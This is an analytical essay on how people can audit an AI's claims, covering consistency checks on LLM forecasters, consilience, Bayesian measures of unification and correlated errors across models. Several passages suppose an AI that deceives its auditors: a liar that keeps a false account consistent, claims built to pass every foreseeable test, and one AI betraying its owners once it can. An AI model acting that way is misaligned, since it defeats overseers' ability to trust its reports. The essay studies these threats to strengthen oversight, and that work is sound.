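| The chances that something will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
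| A total that can only grow, or a record time that can only fall, does so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule is a form of Bayes's rule, and both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more involved checks like this one may keep exposing errors as models improve. They may be right, but the last row also uses a stricter standard. Its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong, while the first two rows require more than 20.

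The researchers asked exactly the same question four times and found that random variation could account for less than 20% of the strong violations.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. It measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other paying a dollar if the Republicans do. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The link between consistency and accuracy is useful because an auditor can measure consistency on the day of the forecast, without waiting for the outcome.

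A forecast's accuracy can't be checked until the outcome is known. Testing a forecaster on old questions avoids the wait, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into such tests. Sometimes the question alone reveals the answer. If someone asked in 2020 whether an event would happen before 2030, and a tester can already score the question in 2026, the event has almost certainly happened, because a "no" usually couldn't be confirmed until 2030.

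By 2026, AI forecasters were making money by betting on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one start-up reports that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The 2023 figures therefore don't show how well current systems forecast. A profit like that is much better evidence of skill than consistency is, though the questions were all settled within months.

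### Why an inconsistency proves more than a pass

Contradictory claims can't all be true, so finding a contradiction proves there is an error, but claims can be wrong in many ways without contradicting each other. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never breaks the rules about opposites, rewording or Bayes, and a chess program that rates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks, but neither is useful.

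Suppose the engineer asks the AI a hundred related questions about the alloy. She thinks its answers would all fit together 95% of the time if its claim were true and 80% if it were false, because a capable system can usually keep a false account consistent. If the answers do fit together, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, and her confidence in the claim rises from 20% to 23%.

A contradiction also doesn't always refute the claim the engineer cares about. If the AI gives the alloy a 95% chance of lasting 40 years and an 80% chance of lasting 30, it has made a mistake. But the mistake may be in the second figure, and the alloy may well last. She should not rely on either number until she finds out where the mistake came from.

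A developer can also reduce one kind of inconsistency without reducing the others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass certain checks might likewise improve its results on those checks without making it more accurate, which could weaken the link that Paleka and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy.

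Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might help catch a lying AI, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a liar that invents each answer separately. But a more capable liar could answer every question as if its lie were true. Its answers would then agree with one another, and an auditor would have to compare them with something outside the AI to detect the lie.

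The checks can also give false alarms, because two wordings that look equivalent may describe slightly different events. Some forecasts also affect the events they predict. If an AI predicts that a bridge will collapse, the authorities may close and repair it, so the AI's best answer depends on whether they will hear the prediction. Fluri and colleagues say that their method does not yet handle such cases, which are common when people use forecasts to make important decisions.

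### Two AIs that agree on everything people can check

In the discussion under *The Problem*, Roko Mijic argued that people could rely on "Guardian Angel" AIs much as they rely on lawyers and financial advisers. He thought that people who had a choice would probably choose faithful advisers more often than deceptive ones. A critic doubted that this would work with AIs far more intelligent than humans. Two such AIs might agree on everything that humans can check but contradict each other about something they learned through vast experience and can justify only by referring to that experience. The critic asked how people should then decide which AI to trust.

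A third commenter asked for an example, because the situation seemed hard to arrange. If the AIs care which of them people believe, something will presumably turn out differently depending on which one people believe, so their predictions must differ for some future date. A binary search can find when they start to differ. If the predictions already differ for the date halfway between now and then, the search continues in the first half of the period, and otherwise in the second half. With a disagreement five years away, six halvings narrow the start of the disagreement to a period of less than a month.

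The critic replied that the AIs might agree about everything people could check within three months and disagree about the consequences of actions in five years. Repeatedly halving the interval would still find the date when their predictions diverge, but that date might be four years and ten months away.

Which of them is right depends on what causes the difference and when people have to decide. Suppose one AI predicts that the engineer's alloy will last 40 years and another predicts that it will snap without warning in year 31. If she asks only about visible cracks, she will find no difference before year 31, which doesn't help her this year. But if the second AI attributes the break to tiny pores that grow a little every month, the two also disagree about what a microscope will show next spring. The search can then work if she looks for differences in anything she can measure, not just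 in the outcome she cares about. It can also work if she can wait, or can reverse her decision once the difference appears.

The critic is right when people have to commit to a decision before they can see any difference between the predictions, and sometimes only acting on the decision would produce that difference. If the AIs disagree about what will happen when the bridge opens, keeping it closed leaves both predictions untested. A disagreement about one of the AIs is harder to check. If one warns that the other will betray its owners as soon as it can get away with it, both may predict good behaviour until then.

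Mijic answered that AIs will develop track records, and that the vast majority of claims can be checked at least partly, given time and resources. This may be true of claims in general, but someone who must act on a claim now needs either a check that can be finished in time or a reason to think that the AI's good record on other questions carries over to this claim.

The search also cannot start unless some outcome depends on which side is right. Two AIs could agree about every effect of fish farming, on the fish and on the people who eat them, and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

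### Claims that only experts can assess

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He called a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can assess it, and exoteric if a novice can assess it too. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, an ordinary person could only have guessed whether this was true, but anybody on the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell on the day.

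The people who need to trust an astronomer now will not be alive to see the eclipse predicted for 2130, but they can check the same methods against eclipses that happen sooner. The engineer's claim about the alloy is harder to check early. Anyone will be able to see in 40 years whether the alloy has cracked, but there may be no similar alloy that will reach that age sooner.

Some fields may never offer a check like the eclipse. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defined a cognitive island as a field in which people need expertise to recognise other experts. Such a field has no test of expertise that an outsider can use, and no link to another field that has one. The imaginary tablets might have formed an island if their translation had not mentioned an eclipse, which linked them to astronomy.

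Ethics is a plausible example of an island. Biologists can test whether fish avoid injury, but no biological result settles how much a fish's pain matters. Nguyen thinks outsiders have some resources for finding good advisers on an island, but he warns that they may fall into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. People with poor judgement choose advisers whose judgement is also poor, and the advice makes their own judgement worse. An AI that learned to give moral advice its users approved of could have the same effect on them.

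Consistency checks can be used even when none of a claim's consequences can be tested against outside evidence, because they compare a model's answers with each other. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again about versions of the same people with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that this makes no sense. Passing the check wouldn't show that the decisions were right, though, since a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

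### Depending on who asks

Some people can also be able to check a claim that others can't. Suppose a company's AI discovers an attack on a common kind of encryption, and the company publishes the attack with a formal proof that it works as described.

Anyone with a suitable computer can check the proof. But a bank that relies on this kind of encryption wants to know whether its messages are safe, and only a cryptographer can tell whether the theorem applies to its system. She may find that the attack does not break that system but suspect that a better version would. She cannot check that yet either, but other researchers can try to improve the attack because the company has published it.

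Suppose a government urges banks to replace their encryption because of a discovery it keeps secret. People with access to the discovery can examine the reasoning and, if it includes a practical attack, try the attack on a key of their own, but a bank without access can do neither.

If there is a practical attack, its holders could let a sceptic test it without revealing how it works. She would encrypt a message with a new key, just as the auditor multiplied two secret primes, and see whether they could read it. Success would be strong evidence that they could break that kind of encryption. She still would not know how much the attack costs or who else has it, and a bank would want to know both before deciding how quickly to replace its systems. Without a demonstration, outsiders can watch whether the government hurries to replace its own encryption, but a cautious government might do that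 even if the attack were still far from practical.

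## Why agreement between different kinds of evidence counts for more

An auditor who has found several testable consequences of a claim must decide how to spend her time. The engineer could bend twenty more samples of the alloy in the same machine, or bend a few and then examine the metal in a quite different way. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century Cambridge scholar, argued that success in a different kind of test is far stronger evidence than another success of the same kind. He called this agreement between different kinds of evidence "consilience", meaning a "jumping together".

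### Whewell's ranking of tests

Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, lists Whewell's tests in order of severity. The mildest is consistency, which requires a hypothesis to fit the facts it was invented to explain. Prediction is harder, because the hypothesis must also fit facts of the same kind that nobody has observed yet. Consilience is harder still, because the hypothesis must fit facts of a different kind. Whewell thought that consistency and prediction showed a hypothesis to be valuable and probably true in large part, but that only consilience was enough to establish it.

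Suppose the AI backs its claim about the alloy with a theory that particles too small to see are scattered through the metal, and that the closer together they are, the more they slow the growth of cracks. The theory doesn't specify the distance between the particles, so the AI works it out from ten samples in the bending machine and gets 50 nanometres. The theory is then consistent with those ten samples. If an eleventh sample behaves in the same way, the theory has made a successful prediction. The engineer could also measure the distance by scattering X-rays off the metal, which involves no bending and could give 20 or 200 nanometres. If she gets 50 again, she has a case of consilience.

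Bending more samples would not reveal a fault in the bending machine, just as repeating the neurotransmitter experiment would not have revealed its mistake. X-ray measurements could expose the machine's fault by disagreeing with the bending results, because the fault would not affect them.

Consilience also requires more than consistency, which a capable AI can maintain in a false account. The engineer has to establish each set of facts separately from the theory. If she takes the X-ray figure from the AI's own report, she learns only that the AI is consistent, just as several witnesses who repeat one source would be consistent with each other.

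Whewell himself used the word "coherence" for something more demanding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes as consilience that happens over time. Newton needed no new assumptions when he extended his theory of gravity from the planets and the Moon to the tides. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, could extend their theory to the weights of things only by supposing that phlogiston had negative weight.

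### The argument from coincidence

Whewell's main example was Newton's law of gravitation, under which bodies attract each other with a force that falls off with the square of the distance. Newton could derive this inverse-square relationship from facts that seemed unrelated.

By Kepler's third law, a planet four times as far from the sun as another takes eight times as long to orbit it. In a nearly circular orbit, a planet's acceleration towards the sun is proportional to its distance divided by the square of its period. The farther planet's acceleration is therefore 4/64, or one sixteenth, of the nearer one's, as an inverse-square law requires.

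Newton could also get the law from a single planet. Each planet moves in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse farthest from the sun stays almost still from one orbit to the next. The philosopher Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, puts Newton's result in modern form. If the force varies as the distance to the power λ, and the farthest point moves forward by p degrees in each orbit, then for a nearly circular orbit:

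λ = 1 / (p/360 + 1)² − 3

If the farthest point does not move, p is 0 and λ is −2, which is again the inverse-square law. If λ were −2.1, the point would advance by about 19 degrees in every orbit, and astronomers would almost certainly have noticed.

Newton inferred the same law from the moons of Jupiter, and it also covered falling bodies. Whewell was struck that it explained all three of Kepler's laws although nobody had seen a connection between them before. His argument for taking such agreement as proof has three premises:

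1. A scientist adjusted the hypothesis to fit one kind of fact, without having the other kind in mind.
2. The same hypothesis, with no further adjustment, also fits the other kind exactly.
3. If the hypothesis were false, it could do this only by an extraordinary coincidence.

William Whewell concluded that the hypothesis must be true. He wrote that the coincidences Newton's theory explained gave it a "stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

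The first two premises are matters of historical record. The third implies a huge likelihood ratio, which still falls short of certainty. Whewell tried to reach certainty by claiming that no false hypothesis had ever achieved consilience. Coko argues that this fails because no survey of the past can show that something will never happen, and because Whewell's two best examples, Newton's theory of gravity and the wave theory of light, have since turned out not to be strictly true.

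An auditor need not worry much about the second reason. Newton's law is still accurate enough for most calculations about planets, and an engineer would be happy with an equally accurate theory of her alloy, as long as her bridge did not depend on the conditions where the theory fails. She would worry much more about a theory that fit different kinds of facts but was badly wrong about the bridge.

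### Measuring what agreement adds

Myrvold worked out how much agreement is worth under Bayes's rule. He measured the support that evidence gives a hypothesis by the logarithm, to base 2, of its new probability divided by its old one, so that one unit of support means that the probability has doubled. For a hypothesis h and two facts e₁ and e₂, he proved that:

support from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

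U measures how far the hypothesis makes the two facts informative about each other. To calculate it, we first need a measure of how informative they are:

I = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) × P(e₂)) ]

I is 0 if learning one fact doesn't change the probability of the other, and positive if it makes the other more probable. U is the value of I when we assume h is true, minus its value without that assumption.

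*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) uses a pair of reports about coin tosses as its illustration. In a version with smaller numbers, two reports each list three tosses of a fair coin, and both read heads, heads, tails. Either they describe the same three tosses (h), or they describe separate tosses of two coins. Before reading them, we give h a probability of 20%.

Neither report supports h by itself, because a fair coin gives heads, heads, tails one time in eight whether or not h is true. But the chance that both reports give this sequence is 1/8 if h is true and they describe the same tosses, and 1/64 if they describe different ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which moves the odds on h from 1:4 to 8:4 and raises its probability from 20% to 67%, or 1.74 units of support.

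The formula gives the same answer. If h is true, I is log₂((1/8) / (1/64)) = 3. If we don't know whether h is true, the probability of both reports is 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0375. This is 2.4 times 1/64, so I is log₂ 2.4, or 1.26. U is therefore 3 − 1.26 = 1.74, and all of the support comes from the agreement.

Myrvold gives a second version that is more useful to an auditor. If we measure support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the extra term becomes the value of I if the hypothesis is true minus its value if the hypothesis is false. Agreement between the facts therefore adds less support the more they would have agreed even if the hypothesis were false.

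Suppose that sound alloys always pass two tests and that unsound ones pass each test one time in ten. Each pass multiplies the odds that an alloy is sound by 10, which is 3.32 units. If unsound alloys pass the two tests independently, the formula subtracts nothing, and two passes multiply the odds by 100. But if the second test repeats the first on the same machine, and any unsound alloy that passes once will pass again, an unsound alloy's chance of passing both is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. I is then log₂ 10, or 3.32, so the formula subtracts exactly what the second pass would have added. Whewell's preference for a different kind of evidence follows from this arithmetic whenever the new kind is less likely to share the old kind's mistakes.

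Astronomers before Newton faced a choice of this sort. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel once round the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. If Mars and the Earth both circle the sun, each figure determines the other, because Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which happens every 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth, neither figure can be worked out from the other. Their agreement supports the sun-centred system for the same reason that the matching tosses support a single coin.

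### What a rival can copy

Ptolemy's actual system included a rule that tied each planet's motion to the sun's, so it fitted both figures too. Similarly, someone who believes in two coins could say that the coins just happened to land alike. These amended hypotheses get the same boost from the agreement as their rivals, but Myrvold answers that they start with a lower probability. Two coins that happen to match three times running are eight times less probable than two coins that may or may not match, so the eightfold boost only brings the two-coin hypothesis back to its original probability.

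Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, recounts an objection from the philosopher Marc Lange. Lange compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in discrete packets with the hypothesis that light behaves as if it did by coincidence. Both hypotheses make the same facts about light informative about each other. Lange held that Einstein's hypothesis should still gain more support from those facts because it explains them. Under Bayes's rule it can't, since the two hypotheses make the facts equally probable. Einstein's hypothesis ends up far more probable only because such a large coincidence was so improbable to begin with.

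Lange's other example was a patient with a rash and an inflamed lining of the lungs. Lupus could cause both, but so could a coincidence of flu, which inflames the lungs, and Bloom's syndrome, which causes the rash. Lupus seems the better explanation because it is a single cause, yet it doesn't make the symptoms informative about each other in Myrvold's sense. Once a doctor assumes that the patient has lupus, she learns nothing more about the lungs from seeing the rash.

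Blanchard attributes the advantage to the starting probabilities. Suppose that each of the three illnesses has a 1 in 100 chance of being present and that each explains its symptoms equally well. If flu and Bloom's syndrome are independent, the chance of having both is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for lupus. The single explanation is therefore a hundred times more probable before considering how well it fits the symptoms. Blanchard accepts that this doesn't vindicate Lange, because a hypothesis that relies on one brute coincidence to cover several facts has the same advantage.

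The dispute makes little difference to how confident an auditor should be, but it affects what she has to check. When an AI's report explains many facts by a single cause, she may find that explanation appealing partly because she believes the alternative causes are rare and unrelated. If flu were common that winter, the two-illness explanation might be the better one, and studying the symptoms alone would not reveal that.

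### When a unifying theory is no surprise

The philosophers Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue in *Unification and Surprise* that finding a theory that unifies different sets of facts is evidence for that theory only if there was good reason to doubt that one existed. On their account, a conspiracy theorist who explains many facts with a single plot has no evidence for the plot, because nobody should be surprised that such an explanation could be found.

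Suppose scientists have data from two very different fields and don't expect a single theory to cover both. Then somebody finds one. The best explanation may be that the true theory covers both fields too, since otherwise the data would probably not have fitted together. Let u be the probability, before the discovery, that the true theory is a unified one. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the true theory were not unified. After the discovery, the probability that the true theory is unified is:

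u / (u + (1 − u) × s)

In Castellani and colleagues' example, u is 2/11, or 18%. If s is 10%, the discovery raises this probability to 69%. The theory the scientists found is slightly less probable, at 66%, because there may be another unified theory nobody has found. If s is 100%, the discovery leaves the probability at 18%. A conspiracy theorist can add secret meetings, forged documents and bribed witnesses to fit any facts, so s is close to 100% and the neatness of the plot is no evidence for it.

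Particle physics offers a case in which s can be estimated. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow noticed that the known particles fit the pattern required by a grand unified theory, which would combine three of the fundamental forces into one. Only about 3% of the possible sets of particles would fit such a pattern. A physicist who was 3% confident that some theory of this kind was true should have become 49% confident on learning this.

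They contrast this with research on how the Indo-European languages spread. One theory tied their spread to farmers moving out of Anatolia, and another to horse riders from the Eurasian steppe. Each was attractive because it linked the languages to another major change in prehistory, but recent genetic evidence has made both more doubtful. Even before then, scholars had built two incompatible unified stories from much the same facts, which was a sign that such stories were easy to build.

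Castellani and colleagues add that a person's surprise is not evidence if it comes from not knowing what other theories are possible. This is a serious problem for an auditor who is less able than the AI. She may be surprised that one theory explains everything in the report, when the AI could have written fifty others that explain it equally well. Exact numbers help her. An AI can tell a unified story about why a company failed whatever the facts are, but a theory that derives the particle spacing from the bending tests can't be adjusted to fit whatever spacing her X-rays measure.

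### Mill's inscription

Whewell compared a hypothesis to the key of a coded inscription. If a key makes sense of the visible letters and then correctly predicts letters hidden under the dirt, it is probably the right key. He compared consilience to two people independently finding the same key from two different inscriptions.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, Whewell's most persistent critic, was not persuaded by the hidden letters. Coko reports Mill's reply that a wrong reading which fitted all the visible letters would naturally fit the few hidden ones too, for example if somebody had written the inscription to have "a double sense". Mill thought this objection applied equally to prediction and consilience, because a different hypothesis might account for the same facts just as well, however many or unexpected they were.

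As a general rule, this is too pessimistic. A person who has forced a wrong key onto twenty visible letters will usually get nonsense from the next twenty, and Mill's remainder is unimpressive partly because it is small. If a claim can be wrong only by mistake, Whewell is right that new kinds of evidence will expose the mistake quickly. But someone could deliberately write an inscription with two readings that both fit every letter, and digging up more of the text would never show which one is right. Whewell's argument that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence" doesn't cover a coincidence that somebody arranged.

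Whewell had an answer of sorts, drawn from theology. He believed that God made the world according to certain ideas and gave human minds the beginnings of those ideas so that people could understand it. Coko suggests that this belief was the real basis for his confidence, since such a God would be unlikely to make a world in which a false idea fitted so many different facts. In effect, Whewell trusted God not to mislead him. A scientist who doesn't share his faith can rely on the weaker assumption that nature isn't trying to persuade anyone, but an auditor can't simply assume this about an AI.

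The alloy shows how much depends on that assumption. The engineer still gives the AI's claim a 20% chance of being true, but now she divides the other 80%. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI has made an honest mistake, and a 5% chance that the claim is false but designed to pass every test available to her. A true claim passes every test. A mistaken one passes each test one time in ten, and the tests are so different that passing one makes it no likelier to pass another. A designed one always passes. Her confidence then changes as follows:

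| Tests passed | True | Honest mistake | Designed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 2.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Any larger number | just under 80% | almost 0% | just under 20% |

Three passes all but eliminate the possibility of an honest mistake. They raise the probability that the claim is true to about 80%, but a thousand more passes of the same kind would not raise it any higher, because a true claim and a designed one pass equally often and the odds between them stay at 20 to 5. If she had ruled out design from the start and put the whole 80% down to honest mistakes, the three passes would have raised the probability to 99.6%. They also make it four times as likely as before that someone or something has arranged the evidence.

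Myrvold's second formula shows why the later tests add so little. If the claim is false, it has about a 16% chance of passing the first test. But a false claim that has passed once is more likely to be a designed one, so its chance of passing the second test is 46%. If it keeps passing, its chance rises to 88% on the third test and 99% on the fourth. Success in one test therefore predicts success in the next, even though the tests share no physical fault. The likelihood ratio of all the passes together can never exceed 16, the 80% chance that the claim is false divided by the 5% chance that it is designed.

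The ceiling depends only on how the chance of design compares with the chance of truth. If the engineer put design at 1% and left truth at 20%, enough passes would take her to 95%. To reach 99%, she would have to put design at about 0.2% before the tests began. She can't get that figure from the passes, so she has to base it on other evidence, such as what she knows about how the AI was trained and whether anything rewarded it for being believed. A claim can be "designed" even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive her, because a training process that rewarded claims for passing tests could produce false claims that pass them.

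A defender of Whewell could object that the example assumes too much. It is hard to make a false claim agree with many different kinds of evidence, and each new kind makes it harder. To fool the engineer, the AI would need a real alloy that bends well, has the right particle spacing under X-rays and still cracks in year 31. Such an alloy may not exist, or the AI may be unable to find it. This is a good reason to start with a lower figure for design when the tests are varied and demanding, and Whewell's phrase about the power of ingenuity is best read as a claim about this difficulty. But whether a forgery is too difficult also depends on the forger's ability. Human forgers have sometimes had enough skill, as the maker of the Piltdown fossils did, and an auditor who is less able than the AI is badly placed to judge what it would find too difficult.

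Once the claim has passed three tests, more than 98% of the engineer's remaining doubt is about whether the AI designed it to pass. A fourth test that the AI could foresee and prepare for would teach her almost nothing, however different it is from the others. She would learn far more from a test that a claim designed to pass might still fail.

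## When lines of evidence are not independent

So far the engineer has seen every test result herself. In practice she would probably send the alloy to a laboratory and read its report, or ask another AI system to check the first one's work. A reported pass may then mean that the alloy passed, or only that the laboratory reports a pass whatever the result. Two reports may agree because the claim is true or because the same fault affected both.

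In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, tested the thesis with a model in which sources can be unreliable, and found that it sometimes fails. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, revised the model. Their version lets an auditor calculate how strongly two agreeing reports support a claim when the reports have something in common.

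### What two reports can share

In the revised model, a claim has test consequences that are more likely to hold if the claim is true but may still fail. Sources report whether the consequences hold. A reliable source always reports correctly. An unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer, either "yes" or "no", regardless of the facts.

The engineer again gives the claim about the alloy a 20% chance of being true. The other numbers she needs are:

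- p = 0.9, the chance that a consequence holds if the claim is true;
- q = 0.2, the chance that it holds if the claim is false;
- r = 0.7, the chance that a laboratory is reliable;
- b = 0.27, the chance that a laboratory is biased towards "yes" (0.3 that it is unreliable, times 0.9 that an unreliable one leans that way).

She receives two reports, and both say "yes". They may come from one laboratory or two. They may both concern the bending test, or one may concern bending and the other the spacing of the particles under X-rays. Claveau and Grenier give a likelihood ratio for each arrangement. They divide the probability of the reports if the claim is false by their probability if it is true, so a smaller number means stronger support. (Dividing 1 by their figure gives the kind of ratio the engineer has used until now.)

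| What the reports share | False case ÷ true case | Value | Confidence after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and consequence | (qr + b) / (pr + b) | 0.456 | 35% |
| Laboratory only | (q²r + b) / (p²r + b) | 0.356 | 41% |
| Consequence only | (qr² + 2qrb + b²) / (pr² + 2prb + b²) | 0.289 | 46% |
| Nothing | (qr + b)² / (pr + b)² | 0.208 | 55% |

When one laboratory reports twice on the same consequence of a claim, both reports can be passes for two reasons. The laboratory may be reliable and the consequence may hold, which has a probability of 0.63 if the claim is true and 0.14 if it is false. Or the laboratory may be biased towards "yes", which has a probability of 0.27 in both cases. The total probability of two passes is therefore 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.41 if it is false. A single pass has the same probabilities, so the second report adds no evidence.

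When two laboratories test the same consequence, two passes can still mislead her if the consequence is false and both laboratories are biased towards "yes". But the chance that both are biased is only 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. The consequence could also be true even though the claim is false, and a second laboratory can't reduce that risk.

The engineer should vary whatever she trusts least. With these numbers, that is the laboratory, so changing it helps more than changing the test. If each laboratory were 95% likely to be reliable, a second laboratory would raise her confidence only from 49% to 53%, whereas testing a second consequence at the same laboratory would raise it to 71%.

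### A perfect record from one source

Suppose that the engineer can afford only one laboratory, but has it test more and more distinct consequences. Replacing the squares in the formula for a shared laboratory with higher powers gives her confidence after any number of passes in a row:

| Passes in a row | Claim is true | Laboratory is biased towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 35% | 53% |
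| 2 | 41% | 67% |
| 3 | 41% | 72% |
| 5 | 39% | 77% |
| 10 | 32% | 85% |
| 20 | 25% | 94% |

Her confidence peaks after three passes and then falls, because even a sound alloy should sometimes fail a test. If each consequence of a true claim has a 90% chance of holding, all ten hold only 35% of the time, whereas a laboratory biased towards "yes" reports ten passes every time. As the run of passes grows, bias becomes the better explanation. A biased laboratory's reports carry no information about the alloy, so her confidence gradually returns to the 20% she started with.

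By contrast, ten passes from ten unrelated laboratories, each testing a different consequence, would bring her confidence to 99.8%. This is why it mattered that Jean Perrin used so many unrelated methods to measure the same quantity in his work on the reality of molecules.

The model also implies that a failure can raise confidence. If the single laboratory reported nine passes and one failure, the engineer's confidence would exceed 99.9%, because a biased laboratory that passes every sample could not have reported the failure. That assumption about bias is extreme. If a biased laboratory instead passed 95% of samples at random, her confidence would be 51% after nine passes out of ten and 39% after ten out of ten, so the mixed record would still give her more confidence, but by a much smaller margin.

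None of this applies if a true claim is certain to pass (p = 1). An unbroken run then never counts against the claim, and the engineer's confidence climbs to about 47% and stays there, the same kind of ceiling she met with claims designed to pass. She therefore has to know how often a true claim would fail before she treats a perfect record as suspicious.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Hartmann and Bovens treated an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time. The reports concern the claim directly, which starts at 50%. Two "yes" reports from the same laboratory raise it to 79%, but two from different laboratories raise it only to 71%. An unreliable laboratory would say "yes" twice running only 4% of the time, so the second "yes" is also evidence that the laboratory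 is reliable, which makes its first report more credible. A second "yes" from a different laboratory does not have this effect.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random and modelled them as systematically biased instead. A badly calibrated machine, for instance, tends to repeat its error. With this change, two fully independent sources always confirm a claim more than one source does. Claveau and Grenier proved that this remains true when the reports concern consequences of the claim, whether the same consequence or different ones. They also proved that two reports that share nothing always confirm the claim more than two that share everything.

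What they could not rescue is the rule that testing a new consequence beats retesting an old one. With a single source, the rule holds only if:

rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0

This can fail only when p + q is less than 1, which means that the consequence is absent when the claim is false more often than it is present when the claim is true. Such consequences are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which more tests were of this kind than of the opposite kind.

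An example with numbers from Claveau and Grenier shows how the rule fails. An AI says a lost Roman town lies under a certain field, and an archaeologist thinks this is 50% likely. If the claim is true, a surveyor has a 33% chance of finding a stone that names the town, and if it is false, a 1% chance. The surveyor is 75% likely to be reliable. If he is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that he is biased and always reports a find. When he reports the stone, the archaeologist's confidence in the claim rises to 79%. If he then reports a different but equally rare find, it falls to 67%, because two rare finds by one person make her suspect him. The probability that he is biased rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

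Using two surveyors doesn't always make the rule hold. In another of their examples, each source is only 50% likely to be reliable, and a true claim shows each sign 25% of the time. Two sources who report the same sign raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 85%, while two who report different signs raise it to 79%. When a single find would nearly settle the matter, having someone else check that find can be better than looking for another.

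Claveau and Grenier compared the arrangements across all possible values of the numbers. Retesting the same consequence did better in 28% of the combinations with one source and in 18% with two. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice, so these percentages are not the chances of meeting such a case. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis can serve as a rule of thumb, but that people should look for a better guide.

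They also found reversals when sources are only partly independent, as they usually are. For example, two teams may use different machines but rely on the same mistaken theory. In the model, making two sources slightly more independent can reduce the support they give, even though making them completely independent always increases it. Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent, and that his original counterexamples disappear under a simpler measure. This removes one objection to the thesis but does not affect the surveyor cases, because they involve no partial independence.

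Osimani and Landes (2023) pointed out in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that real instruments make random errors even when they are reliable, and that biased ones lean towards an answer without always giving it. They also objected that in Hartmann and Bovens's model, a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never becomes a reason to suspect the instrument. In their own model the thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range of cases.

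The result that still held after Claveau's revision is the most useful one for an auditor: a fully independent source is always worth having if the main danger is systematic bias. Such a source is hard to find. An auditor who can't check an AI's work will often ask a different AI to check it, which may have learned from much the same text by similar methods.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

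Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

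Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common, as it does people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed this largely to attractive wrong answers. Whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for an auditor who counts votes. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

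Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel contains. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth:

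effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

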